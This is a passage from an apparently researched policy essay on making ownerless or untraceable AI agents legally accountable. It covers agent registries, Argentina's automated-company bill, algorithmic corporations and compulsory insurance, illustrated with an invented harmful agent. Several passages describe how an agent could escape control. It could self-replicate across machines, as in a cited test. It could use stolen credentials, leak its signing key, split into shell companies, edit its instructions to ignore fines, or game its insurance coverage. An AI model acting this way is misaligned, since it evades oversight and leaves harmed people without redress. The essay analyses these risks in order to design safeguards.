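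Agents can split, merge and duplicate themselves, which complicates registration. If ten copies share a private key, a signature doesn't show which of them acted. This matters little to a victim if the same person is responsible for all ten, but a great deal if someone else has taken one copy and retrained it. Hadfield and colleagues want registries to track each agent's ancestry, whether it exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

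### Rewards and penalties

The designs differ most in how they would get operators to register. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) relies mainly on rewards. A basic registration gives the agent a unique number. A standard one adds details such as the agent's function and the person responsible for it, and brings legal protections, with limited liability as the incentive. A full registration also requires the operator to post a bond, which is money set aside to meet claims, and to adopt a dispute-resolution contract that both people and software can read.

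Limited liability would attract operators, but it would reduce what victims gain from registration. If the invented agent's launcher had registered on these terms, the users would know whom to sue but could normally collect only from the $80,000 wallet and any bond. The bond would have to be $920,000 to cover the rest. A court could still "pierce the veil" and reach the launcher's own assets, but company law usually requires some abuse of limited liability, and carelessness about medical advice might not be enough.

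Blycha and colleagues propose a stricter system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). Every agent whose acts have real consequences would need a registry entry tied to an identified person or company, and a founding document recording who created it and with what authority. Software attached to the agent would check each act in advance and block it or refer it to a human if it exceeded that authority. If the launcher had written a rule against medical advice, the software could have stopped the wrong dose. The system is being simulated on a supercomputer, but there are no results yet.

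| Proposal | Who registers | What the register holds | What happens without registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | The user, or someone else who answers for the agent | A link to a legal identity, which an intermediary could keep private | Platforms and customers may prefer agents with a link |
| Hadfield | Highly autonomous agents that do business | A public identity and, where a person is liable, where to serve papers on them | Businesses with a duty to check would refuse the agent |
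| Hadfield and colleagues | The agent, through a registry that ties it to its operator | The operator, models, supplier and authority | Each business decides, with stricter checks for riskier acts |
| Werbach | Operators who want the legal protections | A number, then more details, then a bond | The operator gets no protection |
| Blycha and colleagues | The person or company responsible for the agent | The creator and the authority given | Participating businesses refuse every dealing |

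AULA has no category for agents without owners and does not allow entries with unclear ownership, so nobody could register an agent set up to act on its own behalf. If an operator died, the agent's credential would eventually expire, and participating businesses would then turn the agent away.

Blycha and colleagues contrast this with what they call the Multi-Agent Systems Report, which Alistair Reid and others at the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department in August 2026. By their account, it found that existing law can deal with harm when a victim can pursue a principal (the person an agent acts for). It recognised that an agent might have no such principal, either by design or because it had outlived or lost one, but left scholars and lawmakers to decide whether such an agent should have legal personality. It also observed that nobody currently has the standing to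 issue and revoke identities for agents in general.

### Senator Warner's bill and existing law

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill in the US Congress, would create a register of some agents. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Commerce Committee. Its main purpose is to open large platforms, such as online shops and social networks, to agents that act for their users. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes the register as one for "trusted AI agents".

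The June discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) covers agents that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a platform that has more than 50 million American customers. Anyone who operates or offers such an agent, including individuals who run one only for themselves, must register with the FTC before the agent uses the platform's special interface. The FTC may let them register by vouching for themselves, and it or an approved certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft doesn't clearly stop the agent from working during that time, so a false name might go unnoticed for six months.

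Registered agents would have to avoid foreseeable harm to their users, keep records, and get the user's permission before passing their authority to another company's agent. The FTC could remove a provider whose agent broke these rules. The draft would let platforms turn away agents from unregistered providers but wouldn't require them to.

The invented agent could fall within the bill if its customers authorised it to book on a platform of that size. Its launcher could avoid registering by using smaller websites, and the host would have no duty to check. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines, so the launcher might face more than 300 violations, but the bill gives the users none of the money. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that the bill as introduced doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation. The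 bill also doesn't address agents that take over a user's browser and so would not need the special interface.

No law in force appears to require the registration of AI agents in general. China registers algorithms and chatbots, according to Hadfield. The EU's AI Act requires providers of certain high-risk systems to enter them in a database, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. Blycha and colleagues think most agents fall outside the database requirement. They also describe a Vietnamese draft law that would give software an electronic identity linked to its owner.

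### Operators who would rather stay hidden

People who want to avoid being sued have a strong reason not to register. Honest operators would register, but victims could often have found them anyway. The person who launched the invented agent would ignore the requirement or give a false name. Pearson largely accepts this, expecting registration to catch agents that were "mostly law-abiding to begin with". A duty to register also would not stop people who want their agents to have no owner. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, writes in Hyperdimensional that he has met people, some of them quite wealthy, who intend to release swarms of ownerless agents as performance art or because they believe software can't be dangerous.

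The usual reply is that an agent depends on other businesses, which can refuse to serve it. Pearson quotes Shruti Rajagopalan, an economist at the Mercatus Center, who would treat an agent that can't show a registration as a "stateless vessel, presumptively unlawful". On the high seas, a country's navy generally can't board another country's merchant ships, but it may board a ship with no nationality without first proving smuggling. Similarly, a host could turn away an unregistered agent without knowing anything else about it.

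Pearson would start with computing, since no agent can run without it, and also suggests making businesses liable for the conduct of any unregistered agent they deal with. Hadfield compares the duty to check with employers' existing duty to confirm that a new worker may legally work in the country. Blycha and colleagues report that banks have begun blocking outside agents from customers' accounts without being told to, partly because nobody has agreed how to verify an agent or who is liable when it goes wrong. But banks have a lot to lose from a bad transfer, and a hosting company that is paid in advance has much less reason to question its customers.

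The comparison with ships also shows how people evade such a system. Opinio Juris' *Is the Captain a Code* (2026) describes vessels in the Baltic Sea and Persian Gulf that broadcast false positions to hide illicit cargo transfers. It also discusses the *Pablo*, a tanker with no known insurer and a history of deceptive practices, which exploded off Malaysia in 2023. Such ships stay in business because others are willing to trade with them.

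An agent has more ways to escape registration than a ship does. The person who launches it could run a downloaded model on a home computer, without a host. The agent might also spread to other people's machines. In a simplified Anthropic test cited by Blycha and colleagues, an openly available model copied itself to all eight computers on a network in four of five trials, though the testers had made the computers trivially easy to break into. An agent could also use a stolen credential, so that the registry would give victims an innocent person's name, or pay a human to open an account for it.

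Foreign hosts are probably the biggest gap, because an agent needs only one host. If 95 of every 100 hosts refuse to serve it, it can rent from one of the other five and run as before. Refusal by payment firms has a more proportionate effect, since an agent loses most of its sales if 95 of every 100 customers pay through firms that refuse it. Hadfield and colleagues warn that an agent shut out of ordinary payments may move to cryptocurrency. They suggest that AI companies train their agents not to use unregulated currencies without a human's approval, but anyone running a downloaded model could remove that training.

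Compliance with other registers depends heavily on how easily someone can check it. In recent years, the UK transport department's roadside surveys have found that between 1% and 2% of vehicles in traffic were untaxed. Cameras can read a car's large plate, and the authorities can tow the car away. The United States has required drone owners to register since 2015, although the requirement lapsed for hobbyists for part of 2017 after a court struck it down. Nobody can read a registration number on a small drone in flight, so the government later required most registered drones to also broadcast an identifying signal.

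Registration does little to identify an operator determined to hide. In December 2018, reported drone sightings at London's Gatwick Airport disrupted about 1,000 flights, and the police never found an operator. Britain made registration compulsory the following year, but someone planning to close an airport would probably not have registered. An AI agent is more like a drone than a car, since its operator can be anywhere. Signing each of an agent's acts would serve the same purpose as the identification signal a drone broadcasts, but only if the businesses receiving its messages refused unsigned ones.

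### Ball's case for registering ownerless agents

In Hyperdimensional, Ball argues that governments should identify ownerless agents rather than ban them. He thinks some will do useful, lawful work, and that a complete ban would push them towards crime, much as he believes the war on drugs made the drug trade worse. Under his proposal, every agent would have a lasting identifier. If an agent has a human user, the identifier would link to that person, and the law would often require this link. An ownerless agent would have its own identifier, and if it committed crimes, the authorities could freeze its assets and businesses could refuse to serve it. Ball would also restrict what ownerless agents can do in the physical world, such as buying houses or operating bulldozers.

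Ball's system is almost the opposite of AULA, and each has an advantage for victims. AULA would keep an ownerless agent out of participating businesses, so fewer people would become its customers. Ball's system would let it trade without a human to sue, but the authorities would know which assets to freeze. In the invented example, freezing the wallet would preserve the $80,000 in it, but the rest of the loss would not be covered unless registration also required a bond or insurance.

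Blacklisting would have little effect if a blacklisted agent could register under a new name. Ball considers linking identifiers to the underlying model, so that serious crimes by some agents would exclude every ownerless agent using the same model. That would make a new name less useful, but it would also punish agents that had done nothing wrong, and a criminal agent could switch to another model. The argument against a ban is also weaker if an ownerless agent can be registered in another way. Under AULA, a person willing to take responsibility for the agent could presumably register it, although the record would not show who had authorised its earlier acts.

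Any identification system also threatens people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Chan and colleagues warn that it could expose people to harassment, discourage whistleblowers and inhibit new ideas, and that hackers might steal the records. They conclude that linking agents to identities may not be appropriate for every use. The US Supreme Court has protected anonymous political leaflets since 1995, so a law requiring a name for every online post would face a serious challenge.

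Ball would still allow anonymous social media accounts, and notes that a website could confirm that a human created an account without learning who that person is. He would not allow anonymous accounts with large-scale computing resources. That limit is sensible for dangerous models, but many harmful agents need very little computing. The Automaton user's agent cost about $2.80 a day, and the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh harmed him with a blog post. A threshold low enough to cover these agents would also cover a dissident renting a cheap server for a website.

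### When the invented agent's host asks for a registration

A law that forbids hosts to run unregistered agents would be hard to enforce. Someone who wants to launch an agent anonymously could rent a computer and tell the host that it isn't for an AI agent. The host can't easily check, because an agent is just another program on the machine. To enforce the rule, the host would have to inspect what its customers run or identify all of them, including those who only want to store photographs. Pearson makes a similar point about any law that treats agents and humans differently.

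If the host identifies everyone and the launcher gives a real name, the users have somebody to sue. How much they recover depends on what the launcher owns. If the launcher has another $200,000 that a court could reach, the users would share $280,000, or 28 cents on the dollar. The launcher might instead pay a stranger $500 to open the account. A judgment against the stranger may be worthless, but the stranger has dealt with the launcher and might help the users find the launcher.

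Pearson suggests making a host liable for an unregistered agent it has served, which would make the host take more care. At $30 a day, the agent would pay the host $10,950 in a year, but the host might owe the users $920,000. Many hosts would probably respond by no longer renting to small customers they couldn't identify, including plenty of harmless ones.

The launcher could still use a foreign host that doesn't check registration, and the next check would then come when the agent tries to take payments. If card companies refuse unregistered agents and nine in ten travellers will pay only by card, 30 people lose $2,000 each instead of 300, and the travellers' total loss falls from $600,000 to $60,000. A payment check would not protect the user who took the wrong dose if the agent gave its health advice for free.

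A registry needs to time revocation carefully, even when the person who launched the agent registered it honestly. Suppose it revokes a travel-booking agent's registration after 50 of the agent's 300 customers lose their bookings, when the other 250 have already paid. Hotels and airlines would then refuse the agent's orders, and those 250 people would lose trips they might still have taken. The registry could prevent some of these losses by banning new sales while letting the agent complete or refund existing ones.

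## Companies run by AI: Argentina's bill and the algorithmic corporation

Registering an agent gives victims a person to sue only if somebody registers it in their own name. Some lawyers and politicians would instead let victims sue the agent itself, or a company that owns the agent's money and is liable for what it does. Using a company requires a smaller change in the law, because companies already have legal personality and an address for legal papers.

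### Companies that an AI could already run

Since 2021, Wyoming has let a DAO register as a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, normally risk only what they put in. The company can leave much of its management to smart contracts, but it must name a person or firm in the state to accept legal papers. It dissolves if it approves no proposals and takes no action for a year. A 2024 state statute offers legal personality to decentralised nonprofit associations with at least 100 members.

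The five token buyers in the invented example do not qualify under the 2024 statute because they are too few and want a profit, but they could form an LLC. The users would then have a defendant and an address for serving legal papers, but they would lose the argument that the buyers are partners who owe the $920,000 the wallet cannot cover. The users might not learn the buyers' names either, because Wyoming's public filings do not have to list an LLC's members.

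The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that an LLC could continue to exist without members. In his scheme, one person forms the company and adopts an operating agreement (the company's internal contract) that commits it to follow a program's decisions. That person then transfers money to the company and resigns. The model statute that many states follow dissolves an LLC after 90 days without a member, but Bayern thought the operating agreement could override this. In a variant, two companies own each other, so each always has a member.

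No court appears to have tested the idea, and a judge could find that the empty company had dissolved. If it did work, a victim would at least have a named defendant, unlike the victim of an agent that has only a wallet. According to *How to Count AIs*, another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, called for a ban on businesses run by algorithms, arguing that they would mostly be useful for crime, and worried that they would move to whichever jurisdiction regulated them least. That worry is realistic in the United States, where a company formed in one permissive state could generally trade in all the others.

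### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 that would replace the country's company law, in force since 1972. Article 14 of the draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), defines an "automated company" as one that does its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operation. The company must declare this in its charter and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It is liable with its own assets for harm its agents cause to others.

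The draft is less radical than President Javier Milei's description of these as companies in which human shareholders are optional. Article 1 requires one or more persons who contribute to the company and bear its losses. A "person" can be another company, and Article 24 lets one single-member company own another, so a long chain of companies could separate an agent from any human. The bill also creates a separate format modelled on a DAO. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), this format needs a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at its formation.

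Members of an ordinary automated company would owe only the contributions they had promised, even if the company failed to pay its taxes. A court could reach their personal assets if they had used the company to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, and the victim would not have to prove intent to defraud. But under the draft, judges are to use this power sparingly. The charter must state the company's capital and each member's contribution, but Article 14 itself sets no minimum capital and does not require insurance.

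Some less noticed articles would help victims more. A company without an office must register an electronic address, and legal notices sent there bind it, so plaintiffs would not have to argue that a help chat box is a valid place to serve papers, as the CFTC did with Ooki DAO. The draft also forbids hidden members and people who lend them their names, and makes both liable without limit if the company cannot pay. Someone who launched a service and paid a stranger to act as its owner would therefore gain no protection, though a victim would still have to discover the arrangement.

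In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, who also wrote *How to Count AIs*, criticise the bill's Article 14. They call the compulsory name "a label, not a leash", because the bill lacks registries, digital keys and disclosure of the ultimate owners. They are partly wrong about registries, since the draft requires a free public file on each company, with its members' names or registration details. But they are right on their main point, that nothing in Article 14 would help a victim work out which company's agent had caused the harm.

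In June, the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, told senators there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe (Ybarra, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, 2026). The government backed down in August, when Patricia Bullrich, the leader of its Senate bloc, announced that every automated company would need a responsible person (iProfesional, *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana*, 2026). She wanted to avoid a disaster for which nobody was accountable. A rival bill, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana* (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación), also combines automated companies with rules on human responsibility.

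The responsible person could be a company, however, and Bullrich spoke of a "legal person" competent to control automated systems. If that company has no assets, the victim has another party to sue but can't collect compensation from it. The Senate was not due to vote before the second week of September, and it is unclear whether it has voted since.

### Whether losing money would deter an agent

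Milei defended the bill in the Financial Times on 4 June. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, he argued that businesses run by unpredictable AI systems cannot exist without limited liability, and compared the bill to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602. He also cited *Sarcuni*, the ruling that exposed bZx's token holders to liability as partners, to show that existing law does not suit autonomous entities. The case is a poor example because the people behind bZx could have registered a company.

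The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied four days later that legal status would give AI agents access to financial and political systems. He pointed out that the Dutch company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. He also asked how anyone could punish an agent that has no money to lose and no body to imprison.

According to Pearson, Milei answered that an agent that values its survival or resources would fear "bankruptcy, confiscation of assets, or forced liquidation". Harari's question does overlook agents that already have money. A fine would certainly affect Automaton, which stops when its balance reaches zero. But the fine would prevent harm only if the agent foresaw it while deciding how carefully to check a dose, and then preferred keeping the money to finishing the task quickly.

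Even an agent that planned like this would fear only the loss of what it had. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. An agent that cares only about its money will pay for a precaution if

$$c < \Delta p \times \min(L, A)$$

where c is the cost of the precaution, Δp is how much it lowers the probability of the harm, L is the size of the harm and A is the assets a court could take. Suppose a dose-checking service costs $10,000 a year and lowers the chance of a $400,000 injury by five percentage points. It prevents $20,000 of expected harm, so it is worth buying. An agent with $80,000 saves only $4,000 in expected liability and does without it. The agent would buy the service if it had more than $200,000 to lose.

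Pearson raises two further doubts about fines. An agent may learn to treat a fine as an expense worth paying when harmful conduct is profitable enough. An agent that can edit its own instructions might also add an instruction to ignore fines. A large enough loss would still stop it, because it needs money for computing, but the harm would already have happened.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib accept that AI agents can respond to incentives, but think the law must first establish which agent to punish. In their example, set in 2030, a household lets an AI app improve its internet connection. The app makes 17 copies of itself, which consult another company's model, a group of cheap open-source agents and an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. The cheap agents no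 longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

A court could count the app and its copies as one agent or as 18, and the other models might be separate agents or parts of the same one. *How to Count AIs* distinguishes two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity links an AI's act to a human who might be liable for it. "Thick" identity picks out an AI actor with stable goals of its own, so that a penalty falls on whatever made the decision. Arbel and colleagues want both, because humans often cannot foresee or supervise what their agents do. They compare an agent to a Walmart employee who commits a murder. Walmart may have had no way of knowing the employee's plans, but the employee could have chosen not to commit the crime.

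Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company with legal personality that humans own and AIs run. The government records its human owners, publishes any change of ownership and issues a digital certificate with a secret key. The owners give the key to an AI manager, which can grant narrower powers to other AIs. It might let one agent spend up to $500 on hotel rooms and another only answer emails. An act counts as the company's if it carries the certificate.

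Nobody needs to decide in advance how many AIs an A-corp contains. The A-corp holds the money and computing power they all need, so its manager has a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals and to audit the rest, since a careless subordinate could spend the company's money or expose it to a lawsuit. Companies whose managers choose badly run out of money and close. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with consistent goals, and to obey the law because paying damages would leave them fewer resources to pursue those goals.

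The certificate works best for contracts. A hotel can insist on a signed booking, but accident victims have no chance to ask for a signature beforehand. The agents in the example had no reason to present a certificate when they joined the contractor's network, and on a literal reading of the proposal, their A-corp would not legally have acted. A court would need a further rule making an A-corp liable for whatever happened on computers it owned or rented. Because A-corps are supposed to hold the computing resources, hosts' records could then link many unsigned acts to a company.

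Another difficulty, as Pearson notes, is that the A-corp presupposes an identifiable human owner, and an untethered agent by definition has none. American company law doesn't solve this problem. A federal statute would have made most small companies report their true owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Even under the proposal, owners would be personally responsible only if they could reasonably have prevented the harm, so an owner who had left everything to the AI manager would have a plausible defence.

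Whether AIs would protect shared funds depends on how long they expect to need them. An agent set up to run a business for ten years loses a great deal if a court empties its account, but one with a single task to finish by Friday loses nothing if the judgment comes months later. A company that already owes more than it owns also has little reason to avoid liability. Once the invented agent has spent its customers' prepayments, causing another injury costs it nothing, because its creditors would take everything in its wallet anyway.

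Market selection is also a weak safeguard. It removes companies that lose money, but carelessness loses a company money only if its victims find it, sue it and collect. A company that hurts people who cannot trace it keeps its resources and grows. Even when a careless company does fail, it has already harmed people.

### Agents that leave the company behind

Pearson uses the term "incidence problem" for the gap between what makes a decision and what the law punishes. When an AI agent acts, the decision comes from a particular combination of a model, code and the information the model has at that moment, but the penalty falls on a company. In an ordinary company, human managers and shareholders feel the loss and change their conduct. If no human is involved, the penalty works only if whatever made the decision cannot easily leave the company.

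An AI agent could avoid being held responsible in several ways. It could use its certificate for legitimate business and act without it when it wanted to hide. It could publish its secret key, so that a signature would no longer show who had signed. Or it could run many companies and let one fail.

Humans have long used the last method. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had split his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. A pedestrian badly injured by one of the cabs sued him personally, but the New York Court of Appeals held that the companies' small assets and thin insurance were not enough to make him liable. It suggested that a claimant might recover from the whole group by showing that the companies were really one business. An AI agent could set up a hundred companies in an afternoon, so legislators who adopted the A-corp would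 probably need to make all companies under the same control liable for one another's debts.

Arbel and colleagues expect many agents to want an A-corp anyway, because customers will insist on one. They argue that an agent outside an A-corp "cannot hold property, make contracts, or be sued". That is true in law, but an agent with a wallet can spend money and sell services without any legal right to do so. They accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough, and they would make A-corps compulsory in fields such as finance and health care.

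### State laws against legal personality for AI

Several American states have moved in the opposite direction. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies legal personality to AI, along with animals and features of the environment, and Utah passed a similar one in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property or managing companies.

The Idaho and Utah laws would prevent a user from suing the agent itself. They probably would not affect an A-corp, because the company, not the AI, would be the legal person. Ohio's bill would prevent an AI from running an A-corp. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, agrees with these legislators and writes that agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. A ban on AI personhood prevents an operator from blaming the agent alone in court, but it doesn't help a victim if the operator has vanished.

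### Claims against the money itself

Compensating that victim requires enough money and a way to take it, and Pearson observes that both are much easier to verify than an agent's motives. No one has to treat the agent as a person or know whether it fears losing money. Pearson quotes Shruti Rajagopalan, who notes that an arrested ship secured recovery "even when the owner was insolvent, beyond the jurisdiction, or unknown".

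Maritime law gives private claimants this remedy. On land, they usually have to sue a person and then ask the court to seize that person's property. A legislature could create a similar claim against an agent's assets and require public notice, so that anyone claiming to own them could come forward. The statute could also rank injured people ahead of the agent's lenders, as maritime law often does for collision victims.

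A ship is often worth more than the damage it does. An agent built from free software has almost no resale value, so the victims could get little beyond its cash. To reach the cash, a court needs somebody who can move or freeze it, and that depends on where the agent keeps it:

| Where the money is | Who could obey a court order | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A bank or cryptocurrency exchange | The bank or exchange | The agent may withdraw the money first |
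| A token whose issuer can freeze it, such as the dollar-backed USDC | The issuer | The agent may swap it for another currency |
| Ether or bitcoin, with the key on a rented computer | The host, if it can read the machine | Some hosts rent encrypted machines that they cannot read |
| Ether or bitcoin, with a second key in a custodian's hands | The custodian | Somebody must have arranged this beforehand |

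Courts and police have already used some of these routes. After thieves robbed the cryptocurrency exchange LCX in 2022, LCX brought a case in New York against unknown defendants and the stolen coins. The court ordered the issuer of USDC to freeze about $1.3 million, and LCX's lawyers served the papers by sending the thieves' wallet a token with a link to the documents. In 2021 the FBI took back 63.7 bitcoin that Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, had paid to hackers. The FBI had obtained the key to the bitcoin but did not explain how. An ordinary claimant could do what LCX did if the agent kept its money in USDC, but has no realistic way to obtain the agent's key as the FBI did.

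In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) proposes finding new owners for ownerless agents. If an untraceable agent runs in the cloud, the first party to gain access to its decrypted code and take control would own it. The government could pay a bounty for agents not otherwise worth capturing. Fagan is mainly concerned that ownerless agents will avoid tax and undercut businesses that pay it.

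How much victims recovered would depend on whether the new owner also took on the agent's debts. If not, a stranger who cracked the invented agent's wallet could keep the $80,000 and leave the users with nothing. If the new owner became liable for all $1,000,000, nobody would want the agent. A sensible compromise would be to let the finder keep a reward, say 10%, and hand over the rest. The users would then share $72,000, or about seven cents on the dollar, whereas they would get nothing if nobody could open the wallet.

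### The invented agent as a company

Suppose the person who launched the invented agent had set up an automated company under Argentina's draft, with no required capital. The users could look up the company, send legal papers to its electronic address and win a judgment, but they would collect the same $80,000, or eight cents on the dollar. They could ask the court to make the launcher pay the rest because the company had spent customers' prepayments on its own running costs, and the public file would probably give them a name. That claim could be worth more than everything in the wallet, but it would succeed only if judges were willing to use a power they are supposed to use sparingly under the draft.

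The launcher could also have put the travel bookings in one company and the health advice in another. If the booking company held all the money, each traveller would receive about $267 and the user who took the wrong dose would receive nothing.

Now suppose that every automated company must also lock up $250,000 where its agent can't reach it. The founders of a German limited company must commit at least €25,000, but the company can spend that money on running the business, so it may be gone when a victim needs it. With a locked deposit, the users would share $330,000, with each traveller receiving $660 and the injured user $132,000. The agent would also have more than $200,000 to lose, so if financial losses affected its decisions, it would have bought the dose-checking service. Dividing the business in two would require two deposits.

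But this agent started with $50,000 from six people, who could not have paid a deposit five times as large. They might have given up the idea, or launched the agent without a company. Pearson warns that capital requirements work like a tax, and that high requirements push business towards places with lower ones. An agent without backers would have to earn its deposit as an unregistered business before it could register.

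Paying these users in full would require a deposit of $920,000. If 1,000 companies each deposited that amount and ten of them caused losses like these in a year, $920 million would be tied up to cover $9.2 million in claims. Insurers could cover the same losses with much less capital by pooling the risk.

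## Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

Few drivers could pay for a serious crash out of their savings, so most countries make them buy liability insurance. Legislators could require the same of people who run AI agents. Insurance can also make the insured person more or less careful, depending on how the insurer sets the premium.

### The judgment-proof problem in numbers

Suppose an operator can spend $20,000 a year on a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a $1,000,000 loss from 5% to 1%. An operator who would have to pay for the whole loss buys the precaution, because it lowers their expected loss from $50,000 to $10,000 a year. An operator who owns only $80,000 cannot lose more than that, so the precaution saves them an expected $3,200 a year (4% of $80,000) and they do not buy it.

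Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that people with too few assets to pay for the harm they cause also take up risky activities they would otherwise avoid. The operator with $80,000 would launch a careless agent for an expected profit of $30,000, because the agent's $50,000 of expected harm would cost the operator only $4,000 in expected liability. A negligence rule does slightly better than strict liability because a careful operator escapes liability altogether. In this example, it lowers the assets at which the precaution becomes worthwhile for the operator from $500,000 to $400,000.

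Such an operator also has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If insurers charged exactly the expected loss, full cover for a careless agent would cost $50,000 but save the operator only $4,000 on average. The other $46,000 would compensate victims for losses the operator would not otherwise have paid.

The effect of compulsory insurance depends on whether the insurer can observe the precaution. If it can, it charges $10,000 with the precaution and $50,000 without, so the operator spends $20,000 on the precaution to save $40,000 in premiums. If it can't, it has to charge everyone the same, and the precaution saves the operator nothing. Shavell showed that fully insured people then take no care. That is worse than having no insurance, because an uninsured operator with $80,000 in assets would have paid for an equally effective precaution costing $3,000.

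Shavell's injurer is poor but easy to find, whereas the person behind an untraceable agent may be rich. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, show that these problems affect behaviour differently. Limited assets put a ceiling on what someone pays, while a chance of escape reduces every payment in proportion. Putting both together, an operator's expected saving from a precaution is

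$$q \times \Delta p \times \min(L, A)$$

where q is the chance that a claimant finds the operator and, as before, Δp is the fall in the probability of harm, L the loss and A the assets at risk. If the operator with $80,000 has a 10% chance of being found, the precaution is worth only $320. Hiding also weakens the incentive to avoid small losses. An operator with $80,000 who is easy to find has every reason not to lose a customer's $2,000, but a hidden one expects to repay only $200 of it. A premium avoids this problem if the operator must pay it before the agent starts, when there is no need to find anybody afterwards.

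### Deposits, reputation and escrow

The agent's own money could serve as collateral instead of insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares the two approaches. Requiring a deposit excludes people from an activity if they could afford the expected harm but not the worst case. Requiring insurance excludes fewer people, though some still can't afford the premium. Insurance is the better rule when insurers can observe how careful people are. When they can't, a deposit may be better because it keeps people's own money at stake, whereas paying a premium leaves them with less to lose.

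An insurer would find it difficult to observe how much care an agent takes. It could test the agent before selling a policy, but an agent that edits its own code may behave differently a week later. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes running agents on secure hardware that proves exactly which code is running. An insurer could then end the cover whenever the code changed. But the proof wouldn't show how unchanged code would answer an untested medical question.

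Xu also suggests that agents with no assets could stake their reputation. Each completed job would add to a public score, and an agent that defaulted on a debt would lose some of it. The loss might influence an agent that depends on repeat business, but it would not compensate anyone the agent had injured.

Xu's proposal to hold payments in escrow would do more for the travellers in the invented example, though it would not help the user who took the wrong dose. A smart contract would keep each customer's money until the agent had delivered the service. The agent started with $50,000, took $600,000 in prepayments and has $80,000 left, so it must have spent at least $570,000. With escrow it would have run out of money much earlier, and the travellers could have had refunds. However, the agent would need other funds to pay hotels in advance, and the smart contract would need a reliable report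 that the guest got the room.

### Who would buy the policy

Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, a report for the Institute for Law & AI, recommend compulsory insurance for some uses of AI and strict liability for some of the harm. They think the case for requiring insurance is stronger for agents than for self-driving cars. A carmaker can spread its losses over a fleet and pay them itself, whereas losses from agents are likely to vary much more from one developer to the next. Three of the seven authors worked for the Japanese insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa or its research lab, so they had an interest in the answer. Weil and colleagues concede that the requirement would be hard to enforce against people who misuse AI, especially with open-weight models.

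Pearson suggests requiring insurance for anything risky an agent does, perhaps even buying computing power. But insurers set premiums largely from past claims, and an agent that can abandon its legal identity after a claim also abandons its record. Higher premiums and deductibles, which normally keep policyholders careful, would then have little effect. Pearson adds that a capable agent might study its policy and arrange for any harm it does to fall outside the coverage.

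Somebody also has to take out the policy. The agent can't do so in its own right because it has no legal personality, and a launcher who wants to stay hidden won't give an insurer a real name. A false name makes it harder for victims to claim, as *Cameron v Liverpool Victoria Insurance* (2019) showed. A hit-and-run driver injured Bianca Cameron, who identified the car and its insurer. But the insurer believed the policyholder didn't exist, and nobody could identify the driver. The UK Supreme Court refused to let Cameron sue the driver as a "person unknown" because she couldn't serve papers on them. Without a judgment against the driver, she couldn't make the insurer pay. A law on agents would therefore have to let victims claim directly from the insurer, using only a policy number.

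The host is a more realistic buyer. It could take out one policy for all the agents on its machines and add the cost to their bills, much as a car-hire company insures whoever drives its cars. Or it could refuse to start an agent without proof of cover. It would then have to check an insurers' database each time it sent a bill, since most policies last for a year and an agent may run for much longer. Payment firms and online marketplaces could make the same check, which would catch some agents running on home computers.

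British experience with cars suggests how much work it takes to enforce compulsory insurance. The *2024 Annual Report and Accounts* of the Motor Insurers' Bureau, a non-profit company that insurers fund, records 961,844 letters to drivers suspected of having no insurance. In response, 627,053 people put their cover in order. Police still seized almost 160,000 uninsured cars in 2025, and the Bureau estimated that about 300,000 were on the roads each day, according to TransportXtra's *Record 160,000 uninsured cars seized in the UK* (2026). Nobody can send such a letter if the person who launched an agent is unknown, so enforcement would depend almost entirely on businesses willing to cut the agent off.

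### What insurers sell and what they avoid

Most older business policies don't mention AI. In 2024 the reinsurer Swiss Re warned of "silent AI", meaning AI losses that insurers cover without having priced them. Weil and colleagues cite a law firm that had not yet seen an AI exclusion in a traditional policy.

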